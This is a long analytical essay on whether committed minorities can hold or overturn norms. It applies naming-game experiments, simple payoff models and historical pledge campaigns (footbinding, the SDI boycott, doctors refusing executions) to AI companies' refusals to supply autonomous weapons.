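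The decisive factor in this result was people's reluctance to drop a name, rather than the groups. If everyone drops the losing name immediately, the majority erases the new name almost wherever it appears. When people often keep both names, the new one has time to spread. If they are even more reluctant to drop one, neither name wins and both persist. A small minority won under a narrower range of conditions in groups of five than in pairs, but the range widened again in much larger groups. An organization that officially requires human approval but tolerates exceptions is a little like a person who keeps both names, and under this model it is more vulnerable to a persistent minority than an organization that tolerates none.

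Disagreement within the majority also helps a committed minority. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that the share of committed people needed to win falls as the opinions of the uncommitted become more diverse.

### When everyone wants change and nothing happens

In the basic versions of these games, both names are equally good. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler studied people who come to prefer a new norm but are penalised for adopting it early. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each period, randomly paired players chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue, which made blue the norm. Players' preferences then switched one by one until everybody earned more from green. Players whose colour differed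 from their partner's paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour, so the first to leave blue paid the most.

The tipping threshold in this game is

*T* = 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

where *b* is now the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and *p* the maximum penalty for a mismatch. If change brings no benefit, half the group has to move before the rest have a reason to follow. If the benefit is 40 per cent of the penalty, the threshold drops to 30 per cent.

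No confederates pushed green, so change had to start with players willing to lose money at first. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups with a threshold below about 35 per cent would switch to green, and that groups above it would stay with blue even after everyone preferred green. Their predictions were correct in 96 per cent of the groups. The first people to switch tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more than others.

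In one condition, participants chose the penalty for mismatches themselves. They set it too high and so kept a norm that had become bad for all of them. The same mechanism could protect a good norm. If AI companies expected heavy criticism for supplying autonomous weapons, they might keep refusing for some time after most had privately come to favour selling them.

### Populations of language models

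*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by language models instead of people. Each population had 24 or 48 copies of one model. In every round, two copies each chose the letter Q or M. Each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its last few rounds.

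A single copy with no history showed no significant preference for either letter. Yet populations that started without a convention settled on M more often than on Q, in 26 of 40 runs for one model and in all 40 for two others. M was, in this sense, the stronger convention. The team then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added copies that always chose the other. Ashery and colleagues counted how many it took to overturn the agreement:

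| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that the population gave up Q without any committed copies, and 67 per cent is no longer a minority. Each count comes from only three to ten runs, with models released in 2023 and 2024, so the exact numbers are weak evidence, but their spread is more informative. With the same payoffs and nearly the same set-up, the critical mass ranged from zero to two thirds of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the minority attacked. If the critical mass can differ that much between two arbitrary letters, there is no reason to expect a rule about who may decide to kill to tip at the same point as a name for a face.

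### Is a quarter enough?

Headlines such as Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* have popularized the 2018 result as a general law. Four premises would have to hold for it to imply that a quarter of the staff at AI companies, or a quarter of the firms, could change what the industry sells to armies. None of them holds where a few executives make the decisions.

In the experiment, every player's choice counted equally, and nobody knew who was committed. In a company, a handful of people decide whether to take a contract, and they would still decide if a quarter of the workforce signed a letter against it. Threshold models can explain how such a letter gathers names, because a worker who wonders whether to sign resembles Granovetter's teacher who wonders whether to strike. They do not explain whether management gives in. That depends on how much the protest harms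 the company, and ten specialists it cannot replace may matter more than a thousand workers in easily filled jobs. Treating the executives as the population does not help much either, because a quarter of eight executives is two people, and their personal views and powers would matter far more than their share.

The players also met in pairs and never saw a group-wide count, whereas employees argue in teams and on mailing lists and can count the signatures on a letter. The simulations by Iacopini and colleagues suggest that such differences change the critical share, but they give no simple rule for whether it rises or falls. Executives at rival firms barely interact in the experiment's sense, since they learn about each other's contracts from announcements, or perhaps never if the work is classified.

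The experiment had no outside authority that could order the players to use a name or change what they earned from using it. But a government can pay more for unrestricted AI or exclude suppliers that impose limits, which changes the thresholds of all the firms at once. In Granovetter's square, the equivalent would be an announcement that the police will make no arrests, after which the crowd might riot without any new instigators.

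The premise about cost is probably the most important. Players did not care which name they used and lost money only when their names did not match. Once most of a group had switched, the rest made more money by switching too, so the new norm sustained itself. A company that refuses a weapons contract gives up the revenue whatever its competitors do, and if they all refuse, accepting the contract may become more lucrative. This situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a naming game. A quarter of the firms could refuse without starting a cascade, unless the others would follow the norm once enough firms did, or staff and customers punish firms that sell.

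Money can also make the critical mass smaller for the other side. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent was enough when the new name paid twice as much as the old one. Suppliers that will sell to any army, whatever others do, are a committed minority. If most firms currently refuse to build weapons that attack people without a human decision, those suppliers may need far less than a quarter of the market to overturn that norm, which the signers of the 2018 pledge defend.

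## When a committed group can hold a norm and when it only delays the loss

People who defend a norm start from a stronger position than people who attack one, because nearly everyone still follows the rule. Defenders only need the uncommitted majority to keep finding it worthwhile to follow. A small model, devised here as an illustration, shows when the majority will do so. Its numbers are assumed and are not estimates for real companies or armies.

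### The small model

Imagine a market of suppliers that sell AI to armies. Each supplier either keeps human control over the decision to attack or delegates that decision to the machine. Let *x* be the share of suppliers that keep human control. They earn

*x*

and those who delegate earn

(1 − *x*) + *g* − *s*·*c*

The terms *x* and 1 − *x* make each course more profitable the more common it is, for example because buyers build their procedures around whatever most suppliers offer. The term *g* is the private gain from delegating, such as a contract open only to suppliers that set no limits. The committed suppliers, a share *c* of the total, keep human control whatever they earn. Their sanctions have strength *s*. With *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, a supplier that delegates loses 0.3 through boycotts, resignations and damage to its reputation. The payoffs leave out the harm to people the weapons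 kill, because that harm does not appear in a supplier's accounts.

The tipping point *x*\* is the share at which both courses pay the same:

*x*\* = (1 − *x*\*) + *g* − *s*·*c*

*x*\* = (1 + *g* − *s*·*c*)/2

When more than *x*\* of the suppliers keep human control, keeping it pays better and uncommitted suppliers that had delegated come back. When fewer do, delegating pays better and the uncommitted leave. The committed never leave, so *x* cannot fall below *c*. That gives three cases:

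- If *c* ≥ *x*\*, the norm recovers from any defection. Even if every uncommitted supplier delegates at once, the committed ones are numerous enough to make it worthwhile for the others to return.
- If *c* < *x*\* < 1, the norm lasts, but a large enough defection ends it. "Large enough" means more than 1 − *x*\* of all suppliers.
- If *x*\* ≥ 1, the uncommitted abandon the norm without any shock, because delegating pays at least as well even when everybody else keeps human control. Only the committed share *c* remains.

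The share that has to defect, 1 − *x*\*, equals 0.5 − 0.5 × (*g* − *s*·*c*). The threshold in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment with blue and green has the same form and predicted well which groups would change. This gives some support for the form of the model, but not for its specific values.

A committed group holds the norm against every possible defection if *x*\* is no higher than *c* even when *g* is at its peak. If *x*\* is between *c* and 1 at that peak, the group holds the norm only against defections no larger than 1 − *x*\*. If *g* keeps rising, it eventually reaches 1 + *s*·*c*, where *x*\* equals 1, and the group then only delays the loss.

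### Eight years or eleven

Suppose that 30 per cent of suppliers are committed, and that *g* starts at 0.2 and grows by 0.1 a year. The tipping point is at first 0.6 without sanctions and 0.45 with sanctions of strength 1. The Pentagon's pressure on AI companies in 2026 to drop their restrictions is an example of a rising *g*.

| Year | *g* | *x*\* without sanctions | *x*\* with *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
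| 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.00 (norm ends) | 0.85 |
| 11 | 1.3 | – | 1.00 (norm ends) |

The norm ends after 8 years without sanctions and after 11 with them. Until then every supplier keeps human control, so counting breaches would not reveal that the norm is becoming easier to break. With sanctions, it survives if 55 per cent of suppliers defect at the start, but only 15 per cent in year 8.

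Commitment without sanctions does not delay the loss of the norm. The committed share affects the tipping point only through *s*·*c*, so if 30 per cent of suppliers refuse to delegate but do nothing to those who do, the norm ends in year 8, as it would if nobody were committed. Their refusal still limits how many suppliers can defect in a shock, and it leaves 30 per cent of the market under human control afterwards.

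The delay equals *s*·*c* divided by the yearly growth of *g*, here 0.3/0.1 = 3 years. Doubling the sanctions would add another three years. But if *g* doubled every two years instead of growing steadily, the norm would end after about 4.6 years without sanctions and 5.4 with them, a delay of nine months. The delay would also shrink, from three years to about 15 months, if *g* grew steadily but uncommitted entrants enlarged the market by 10 per cent a year, because the committed share would fall.

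### From delay to holding

The norm recovers from any defection when

*c* ≥ (1 + *g*)/(2 + *s*)

With *g* at 0.2, this requires a committed share of 60 per cent without sanctions, 40 per cent with *s* = 1 and 30 per cent with *s* = 2. The group in the example could secure the norm for now by either recruiting another tenth of the market or doubling its sanctions, but neither would be quite enough a year later, with *g* at 0.3.

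No fixed group can keep up with a gain that grows forever, so the norm can last only if something stops *g* from growing. A law or a cheaper way of keeping a person in charge might do this. If *g* levelled off at 0.8, its growth alone would never end the norm for the original group with *s* = 1. The tipping point would stay at 0.75, and the norm would survive any defection of up to a quarter of the suppliers. For the norm to survive every defection, the group would have to grow to 60 per cent or raise *s* to 4.

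The same cap would achieve far less after the norm had ended. With 30 per cent committed and *s* = 1, the norm survives until *g* reaches 1.3, but once it has ended, the others return to it only if *g* falls to −0.1. That means a supplier would have to lose by delegating even before any sanctions from the committed group, for instance through a fine.

Stronger sanctions may be hard to get, because they can also hurt those who impose them, which the small model ignores. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) takes this harm into account. In its model, two developers race for a prize, and skipping safety precautions is cheaper and faster but risks a disaster that wipes out the offender's winnings. Developers may first promise each other to be safe. If one breaks the promise, the other can slow the offender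 down, but only by slowing itself down as well. Some developers promise and cheat, and others keep their promise but leave punishment to others.

In a model by Han and colleagues, when skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, developers tend to skip them even though everyone would be better off with safety. In that range, promises backed by sanctions produced more safety than punishment alone. But developers in the model could sanction only those who had promised. Such sanctions would not change the incentives of an arms supplier that never signed anything, though a boycott can, as one did for KAIST in 2018.

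### When payoffs favour defection

*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) is the published work closest to the small model. It studies a population of 10,000 players who tended to copy whoever earned more, after some were replaced with "zealots" who always cooperate. In a game that rewards doing what others do, cooperation among the ordinary players jumped from almost none to all of them once about 15 per cent of the population was committed. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding committed players hardly changed what the others did and mainly lengthened the time they took to settle. In the hawk–dove game, adding them made things worse, because defectors profited from the committed cooperators.

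In the small model, suppliers gain by doing what the others do as long as *x*\* is below 1. When *x*\* reaches 1, a supplier does at least as well by delegating, whatever the others do, just as a player does by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. As *g* rises, the suppliers therefore move from a game in which a committed group can decide the outcome to one in which it has little effect.

The models differ in how consistently people choose the option with the higher payoff. Uncommitted suppliers in the small model always choose what pays better, while Cardillo and Masuda's players sometimes copy someone who earns less. When these players became much less sensitive to payoffs, the committed group needed to be only about a fifth as large. So the small model is probably too pessimistic about researchers choosing jobs, and closer to the truth for companies whose shareholders watch each quarter's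 revenue.

### Stubborn people who face each other

In the voter model, a randomly chosen person copies another person's opinion at each step, regardless of payoffs. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, added stubborn people who never change their opinion. If they all share one opinion, everyone else eventually adopts it. Even a single stubborn person is enough, as Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking co-existence*. But the change can be slow. If 1 per cent of the population is stubborn and everyone else starts with the opposite opinion, it takes about 69 rounds to convert half of the others, where a round gives each person one chance to copy on average.

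When both sides include people who never change their minds, neither side ever wins over the whole population. Average support for the norm settles at the supporters' share of these stubborn people. If 162 people out of 1,000 always support the norm and 18 always oppose it, about 90 per cent of the population supports it on average. There is no tipping point, so one more stubborn opponent lowers the average only slightly.

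How far opinion swings around that average depends on the number of stubborn people and hardly at all on their share of the group. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (2026) shows that with one stubborn person on each side, every split among the others is equally likely. With many on each side, the expected wait for a large swing is very long because it grows exponentially with their number.

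Applied to arms suppliers, the voter model implies that thirty committed suppliers facing one committed seller of autonomous weapons would keep about 97 per cent of the market under human control forever. The small model contradicts this once *g* is large enough, and it is the better guide to contracts because price affects whether companies copy each other. The voter model is better suited to attitudes, such as whether engineers consider weapons work respectable.

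It also assumes that influence is proportional to numbers. Kitching and colleagues relaxed this assumption. If a group's influence grows with the square root of its size, a group of 1 per cent has the influence that 10 per cent would have in the ordinary voter model. A few dissenters can then always win over a few more, so committed people cannot bring about unanimity. Experiments with human participants have found influence that grows more slowly than group size. If the first supplier to sell a weapon without human control attracts more imitators than its size would suggest, the norm may recover from a large defection, but never completely.

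The naming game gives a different result when both sides are committed. Committed attackers need 9.79 per cent of the population to overturn a norm that has no committed defenders. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups*, added defenders. In a simulated network of 200 people, 10 per cent attackers made no progress against 10 per cent defenders in 2,500 time steps. When the attackers made up 12.5 per cent, they overturned the norm within 250. Defenders raise the number of attackers needed, but evidently not by much.

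If committed defenders exceed √10 − 3, or 16.23 per cent, of the population, there is no tipping point and additional attackers make only gradual progress. A pledge campaign that reached this level would protect the norm against sudden collapse but not gradual decline. According to the model's equations, a norm with 10 per cent committed on each side keeps the exclusive support of about 76 per cent of the population. With 20 per cent on each side, this falls to 43 per cent, the rival behaviour has the same share, and the rest accept both. On these assumptions, if a campaign doubled the committed defenders from 10 to 20 per cent but also doubled the committed opponents, the norm would lose its majority.

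This model, like the voter model, has no payoffs or sanctions. It does allow for committed opponents, which the small model does not, and a rising *g* could well create them.

### Commitment that wears off

In all these models, the committed stay committed by assumption. The small model shows why this is hard to check in advance. As long as the norm stands and *x* is above *x*\*, a supplier earns more by keeping human control than by delegating, so a committed supplier gives up nothing. After the norm collapses in year 11, a committed supplier earns 0.3 while one that delegates earns 1.7. Suppliers' behavior before the collapse therefore doesn't show which of them will keep the promise afterward.

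Some members may also abandon the norm earlier, for example because a buyer makes them a special offer. If the committed share fell from 30 to 20 per cent at the start, the norm would end in year 10 instead of year 11, and a smaller defection would be enough to break it in every year before that.

In the model that Mobilia introduced in *Does a Single Zealot Affect an Infinite Group of Voters?*, a zealot could change opinion but tended to return to the favoured one. The word later came to mean someone who never changes opinion, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). A signer who takes a weapons contract, regrets it and leaves fits only the earlier definition.

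Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, studied commitment that people lose for good unless someone wins them over again. A committed person becomes an ordinary one after hearing the opposing name *w* times in a row. The critical mass is then approximately

*p*(*w*) = 0.098 + 0.3 × 0.815^*w*

If members withstand 20 opposing messages in a row, the critical mass is about 10 per cent, hardly more than with perfect commitment. It rises to about 14 per cent if they withstand ten and 21 per cent if they withstand five.

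The group must be larger still if its members are unevenly committed. Suppose half give way after two messages and half after 18, still an average of ten. Averaging the formula over the members then gives a required share of about 20 per cent instead of 14, because the weak half soon stops being committed at all. Long lists of signatures probably contain this kind of mixture. It helps if the most committed members are also the best connected, which is a reason to consider who signs as well as how many people do.

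The worst result for defenders is that when two committed groups oppose each other and commitment can wear off, the safe zone above 16.23 per cent disappears. Sudden tipping then remains possible however many people each side has signed up. Niu and colleagues assume that people lose their commitment by hearing the other side, but money and threats wear down a company's commitment at least as much, so the formula cannot predict when a company will give in. The possibility of sudden tipping does not depend on the exact numbers, though, because it follows from letting committed people change their minds at all.

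### Very long lives that still end

In the small model, the middle case (*c* < *x*\* < 1) is safe only until a large defection occurs. Chance alone will eventually produce one in any finite population, so what matters is how long that takes.

In the one-sided naming game, attackers below the critical mass take exponentially long in the population size to overturn the norm, but the wait shortens quickly as their share grows. In the formula Xie and colleagues fitted, the exponent grows about a fifth as fast with population size when 8 per cent of the population is committed as when 5 per cent is.

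Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, found equally long waits in games with payoffs. If all the committed players cooperate, everyone cooperates in the end, because that is the only state that players cannot leave. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 1 and defecting against a cooperator pays *T*, this happens fast if

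*T* < 1 + *m*

where *m* is the number of committed players for each ordinary one. With 20 committed players per 100 ordinary ones, the limit is 1.2. Above the limit, the wait grows exponentially with the population. The condition resembles *g* < 1 + *s*·*c* in the small model, although here the committed players help by example and by being good partners, not by imposing sanctions. Exponential waits protect whichever behaviour is established. Before the norm ends, they work for human control. Afterwards they work for delegation, and it is no comfort to the committed that they would win in the very long run.

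Norms last this long only in large populations, and the market for advanced military AI has few suppliers. Suppose the small model has ten suppliers, three of them committed, with *s* = 1 and *g* growing as before. Each of the other seven has a 10 per cent chance every year of delegating for reasons of its own, and comes back the next year if the norm has survived. In year 0, the norm ends only if at least six of the seven delegate, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 100,000. By year 8, it ends if at least two delegate, and the chance is 15 per cent. The norm has only about a one in three chance of lasting until year 11.

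Even that is optimistic, because it treats the defections as independent. Suppliers that face the same buyer are likely to receive the same offer in the same year.

### What suppliers believe about the group

A supplier deciding whether to delegate has not yet faced sanctions, so deterrence depends on how large it thinks the committed share is. In the small model, *c* in the formula for *x*\* then stands for this believed share. If suppliers think that 10 per cent are committed when the true figure is 30, the norm ends in year 9 instead of year 11. If they think it is 50 per cent, the norm can last until year 13, unless one of them delegates earlier and the others see that the sanctions are weaker than they expected.

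Centola and colleagues report that players in the 2018 experiment did not know how many people were in their group, yet a committed minority still overturned a norm. Persuasion by repeated contact can work without anyone knowing what share of the group is committed, but deterrence depends on people knowing it. Defenders of a norm therefore have a reason, which attackers lack, to publish a list of names.

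But a pledge can also end a norm sooner if it shows that fewer people are committed than suppliers believed. Suppose that in year 9 suppliers believe 30 per cent are committed, which puts the tipping point at 0.9. Campaigners then publish a pledge that only 10 per cent have signed. If everyone assumes that only the signatories are committed, the tipping point rises to 1 and the norm ends immediately, two years earlier than it would have without the pledge.

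This objection is sound if readers assume that every supplier missing from the list would delegate, but they have good reasons not to. A company may keep human control and still refuse to sign because its lawyers dislike a vague word such as "support", or because it does not want to offend a customer. Some companies that sign are not committed, so even a long list can mislead. The risk that readers will assume the worst about missing names is greatest in a small market where campaigners are known to have asked everyone, because the absences are then hardest to explain in another way. Campaigners can reduce this risk by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only if there are enough, although anyone who knows about the attempt will draw conclusions if no list appears.

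## Earlier pledge campaigns against footbinding, missile defence and executions

Campaigners can also avoid an embarrassingly short list of signatories by starting among people who already know one another. Missionaries in China did this in 1874, when they founded the first anti-footbinding society, for their own converts. Members took a pledge modelled on the American temperance movement's promise to give up alcohol. Footbinding has since disappeared, which makes this campaign easier to judge than recent ones. Enough time has also passed to judge two other refusals, a 1985 pledge by US scientists to take no money for missile defence and the medical profession's rule against helping with executions.

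### Why the footbinding pledge covered sons as well as daughters

When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot and bandaged it tightly, day and night, to form a pointed foot about four inches long. The worst pain lasted for years, and perhaps one girl in ten died. In 1835 footbinding affected 50 to 80 per cent of Chinese women, depending on the place. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish it in 1665 and 1847. Parents continued the practice mainly because they thought a daughter needed bound feet to marry well.

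Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argued that this belief kept the custom going even among families who opposed it. He compared them to a theatre audience in which everyone stands because the people in front are standing. They would all rather sit, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

The argument fits in a small model, which Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested on another custom. Let *b* be the value of a marriage to a family and *c* the cost of binding a daughter's feet. Families meet at random, and their children marry only if both families follow the same practice. If a share *q* of families bind, a family that binds gets *qb* − *c* on average, and one that doesn't gets (1 − *q*)*b*. Both do equally well when

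*q* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*)

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 2. Each family gets 8 if everyone binds and 10 if nobody does, but a family that stops alone gets 0. Binding remains the better choice until 40 per cent of families have stopped, after which the rest gain by stopping too.

A promise not to bind daughters would have done little alone to get families out of this trap, because members' sons could still have married women with bound feet, leaving members' daughters without assured husbands. Members therefore also promised not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. In the example, families that keep both promises and marry their children to one another get 10 each, even if all other families in China continue to bind.

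This works only if the group is large enough to offer each child a reasonable match. Mackie calls the smallest such group *k*. Above *k*, families do better by keeping the promise than by breaking it, and each new member gives everybody already in the group a better choice of matches, so members have a selfish reason to recruit. Below *k*, something else has to keep people to their word. In the first societies, church fellowship did this, since a family that publicly broke its pledge lost honour.

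The tipping point for the whole marriage market is separate from *k* and may be much larger. The reformers tried to lower it by explaining the harm binding did and pointing out that no other country bound women's feet. As people came to value natural feet more, fewer families were needed to tip the market. Once the tipping point fell below the number of families who had already pledged, everyone else would have a reason to follow.

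In 1895 Western women in Shanghai organized a national society aimed at the Chinese elite. Chinese reformers set up their own headquarters there in 1897, and their society eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures can only describe successive generations of girls, because many women whose feet had been bound before 1889 were still alive in 1919, although Mackie presents them as shares of the population. Even so, a custom about a thousand years old disappeared among girls there within about 20 years.

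### Pledges or factory cloth

The speed fits Mackie's theory, which predicts that a convention will end quickly if it ends at all. He also argues that general modernization explains the change poorly, because other family customs changed later and more slowly. Parents still arranged 54 per cent of urban marriages made between 1900 and 1938, for example. In 1865 a missionary reported that only poverty kept some families from binding, so growing wealth should have spread the custom.

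The anthropologist Hill Gates offered a different explanation from Mackie's. In her survey data, binding was more common where girls could earn money sitting down, for example by making textiles at home. She argued that it declined when cheap factory goods made this work unprofitable. The women she surveyed almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding, so she doubted that the societies had much to do with its end outside the cities and the elite. Gates and Laurel Bossen developed the argument in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), which draws on interviews with 1,800 elderly women and describes footbinding as a way to keep young girls at their handwork.

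Mackie replied that the two explanations are compatible. Families did weigh a daughter's marriage against her labour, and the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly through the elite. He also noted that footbinding disappeared for good, while other customs concerning women changed unevenly.

The economic account probably explains the decline in the countryside better. China had roughly 400 million people, so even 300,000 members were less than 0.1 per cent of the population. Mackie's account is still possible, since families married locally and a small society could have ended footbinding in one district, whose families then married into the next. But if hardly anyone in a village had heard of the campaign, a pledge is unlikely to have started the change there. A good test would compare villages that lost their textile income at the same time, some with a pledge society nearby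 and some without.

Mackie hoped that similar pledges would end female genital cutting in Africa, which he considered the same kind of convention. Efferson and colleagues tested whether it was in 2013, in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. If families coordinate on one practice, either nearly all or nearly none of the girls in a community should be cut.

Parents might not answer a survey honestly, so the researchers looked for physical signs of cutting among about 2,300 girls starting school. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, and traces stay on her toenails for several weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked the girls about cutting during a routine medical examination.

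Cutting rates varied smoothly across communities, with no gap between those that cut and those that did not. Only one community had a rate of 100 per cent, and no other was close to 0 or 100. A separate survey of 2,458 adults found that every community had both people who would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice and people who would not. Families that cut their daughters evidently often lived next door to families that did not.

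Efferson and colleagues conclude that a simple coordination trap cannot explain what they found, but they do not rule out a role for marriage prospects. This weakens Mackie's theory as a general account, though it cannot show why footbinding ended in China. It also points to a problem with any public pledge. According to the University of Zurich, where the team worked, a declaration may only gather families who were already inclined to stop. The remaining families have private reasons for cutting that a long list of names does not change.

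There is some evidence on the other side. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal had invented much the same pledge without knowing of his article. He reported that it had been a clear success in one village, Malicounda, and was spreading to others. Because this success would confirm his own theory, his report carries less weight than an independent count of girls who had been cut would.

### The scientists who refused missile defence money

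In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on US scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Critics called it Star Wars. Physics Today reported that David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a petition against the programme among university faculty in mid-June 1985. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

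In the text, which the American Physical Society has reproduced, the signers gave a reason beyond the work itself: the programme wanted prestigious universities to take part to increase its support in Congress, and any researcher who accepted its money would lend it the university's name. The signers hoped their refusal would persuade Congress and the public to abandon the programme.

The campaign grew quickly. By October 1985, 75 per cent of Princeton's physics faculty had signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported. The signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star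 Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut, one of the organizers, later counted nearly 7,000 signers, including 21 Nobel laureates.

These shares are far above the quarter that was enough to overturn a convention in the 2018 face-naming experiment. But SDI did not need most physicists to agree. Its officials told the Los Angeles Times that universities had sent them 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and that they could pay for only 10 per cent. The programme's chief scientist, James Ionson, said the pledge would have no effect because most signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the number of proposals is not evidence of their quality. But even Gronlund conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

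One of them was at Cornell, where she was a graduate student. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that the electrical engineer J.R. Shealy used SDI money for research on growing semiconductor crystals. For Shealy, the programme was a source of funds and had little to do with shooting down missiles.

The pledge asked physicists to refuse SDI research, which many who disliked SDI probably supported. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, commissioned telephone interviews with 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents opposed deploying the system by 62 to 23 per cent but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent.

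Scientists at government and industrial laboratories did not join the boycott, even when they shared its aims. They usually had little say over who paid for their work, and according to Physics Today, signing might have amounted to a promise to resign for some of them. About a dozen scientists sponsored a separate letter for them, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Professors who signed the pledge risked less because they could usually keep their jobs and look for other grants, but the pledge mostly missed the laboratories and companies that would have had to build the system. An SDI official pointed out that very little of the programme's work was basic research.

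SDI eventually shrank. The historian Bateman (2023), in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative*, attributes this mainly to events outside the universities. The fading Soviet threat made it hard to justify spending billions. Three tests of a space-based interceptor between 1990 and 1992 all failed to some degree. Deployment would also have required the United States to change or leave the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. After becoming president in 1993, Bill Clinton cut funding for the interceptors and turned to land-based missiles.

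Bateman's article does not mention the pledge. This is only weak evidence that the pledge made no difference, because he worked mainly in the archives of presidents and intelligence agencies. The review *Aaron Bateman, Weapons in Space* suggests that future researchers look at Congress and the scientists.

Any effect of the boycott would most likely show up in Congress. Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members, and Congress did cut the programme's funding. Time reported that in one round of cuts the House approved $3 billion, almost $2 billion less than the administration had requested. But the sceptics in both parties objected that SDI's managers were rushing towards deployment and skimping on tests. They could have reached that view without any boycott, though the physicists had been telling them for years that the system would not work.

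Missile defence continued despite the pledge campaign against it. Congress has authorized more than $415 billion for missile defence since 1983, according to *The Long, Sad History of Weapons in Space* (Cirincione, 2024).

### Doctors in the execution chamber

US states have carried out most executions since the 1980s by lethal injection, which resembles a medical procedure and requires someone who can find a vein. The American Medical Association (AMA) has held since 1980 that doctors should not take part. Its code of ethics forbids them from injecting the drugs, choosing the injection site, monitoring the prisoner's heartbeat or attending in a professional role. Doctors may certify the death after someone else has declared it.

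The AMA can expel a member who breaks this rule, but it cannot take away a licence, and many doctors are not members. In a survey that Neil Farber and colleagues published in 2001, 41 per cent of the doctors who replied said they would do at least one of the things the AMA forbids, and only 3 per cent knew of any guidelines on the subject.

Nobody has a full count of the doctors who have taken part in executions, because states keep their names secret. In a 2006 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the surgeon Atul Gawande described interviews with four doctors and a nurse who had together helped with at least 45 executions.

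Refusals have stopped executions, however. In February 2006 a federal judge told California it could use its usual drugs on Michael Morales only if an expert made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend but withdrew shortly before the scheduled execution, when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke up. The judge had also allowed the use of a single drug, but the state could not find a licensed professional to inject it and called off the execution. California executed nobody between then and 2019, when its governor suspended executions, though lawsuits over the drugs and procedures were a major reason for the gap.

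Missouri had a similar problem in 2006, after a federal judge ordered it to use an anaesthesiologist in executions. The state wrote to almost 300 and found none willing to take part. In 2007 an appeals court removed the requirement, and the legislature passed a law that hides the identities of execution team members and protects their professional licences. Missouri resumed executions in 2009.

States have protected doctors in other ways too. When North Carolina's medical board threatened in 2007 to discipline doctors who took part in executions, the prison authorities sued, and the state's supreme court ruled against the board in 2009. Under Georgia law, giving a lethal injection is not the practice of medicine.

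Other states have made doctors less necessary. In Kentucky, a technician trained to draw blood and an emergency medical technician insert the needles, an arrangement the US Supreme Court accepted in 2008. In 2024, Alabama executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas through a mask, which doesn't require finding a vein.

The profession's strongest sanction dates from 2010, when the American Board of Anesthesiology announced that it could revoke the certification of any anaesthesiologist who took part in a lethal injection. Many hospitals require that certification, so the sanction threatens a doctor's livelihood in a way that expulsion from the AMA does not, though it does nothing to deter technicians.

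### Whether somebody else would do it

A boycott creates a shortage only if too few people are still willing to do the work. If a task needs *n* people and *N* are willing to do it before the boycott, more than 1 − *n*/*N* of them have to refuse. For SDI's university research, which had money for about 300 of 3,000 proposals, that share was 90 per cent. If an execution needs one doctor and 50 in the state are willing, there is still a doctor to do it after 49 refuse.

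The doctors' refusals worked because a court had reduced *N* by requiring an anaesthesiologist, a rule the profession did not control. Once Missouri no longer needed an anaesthesiologist, it could again choose anyone able to insert a needle.

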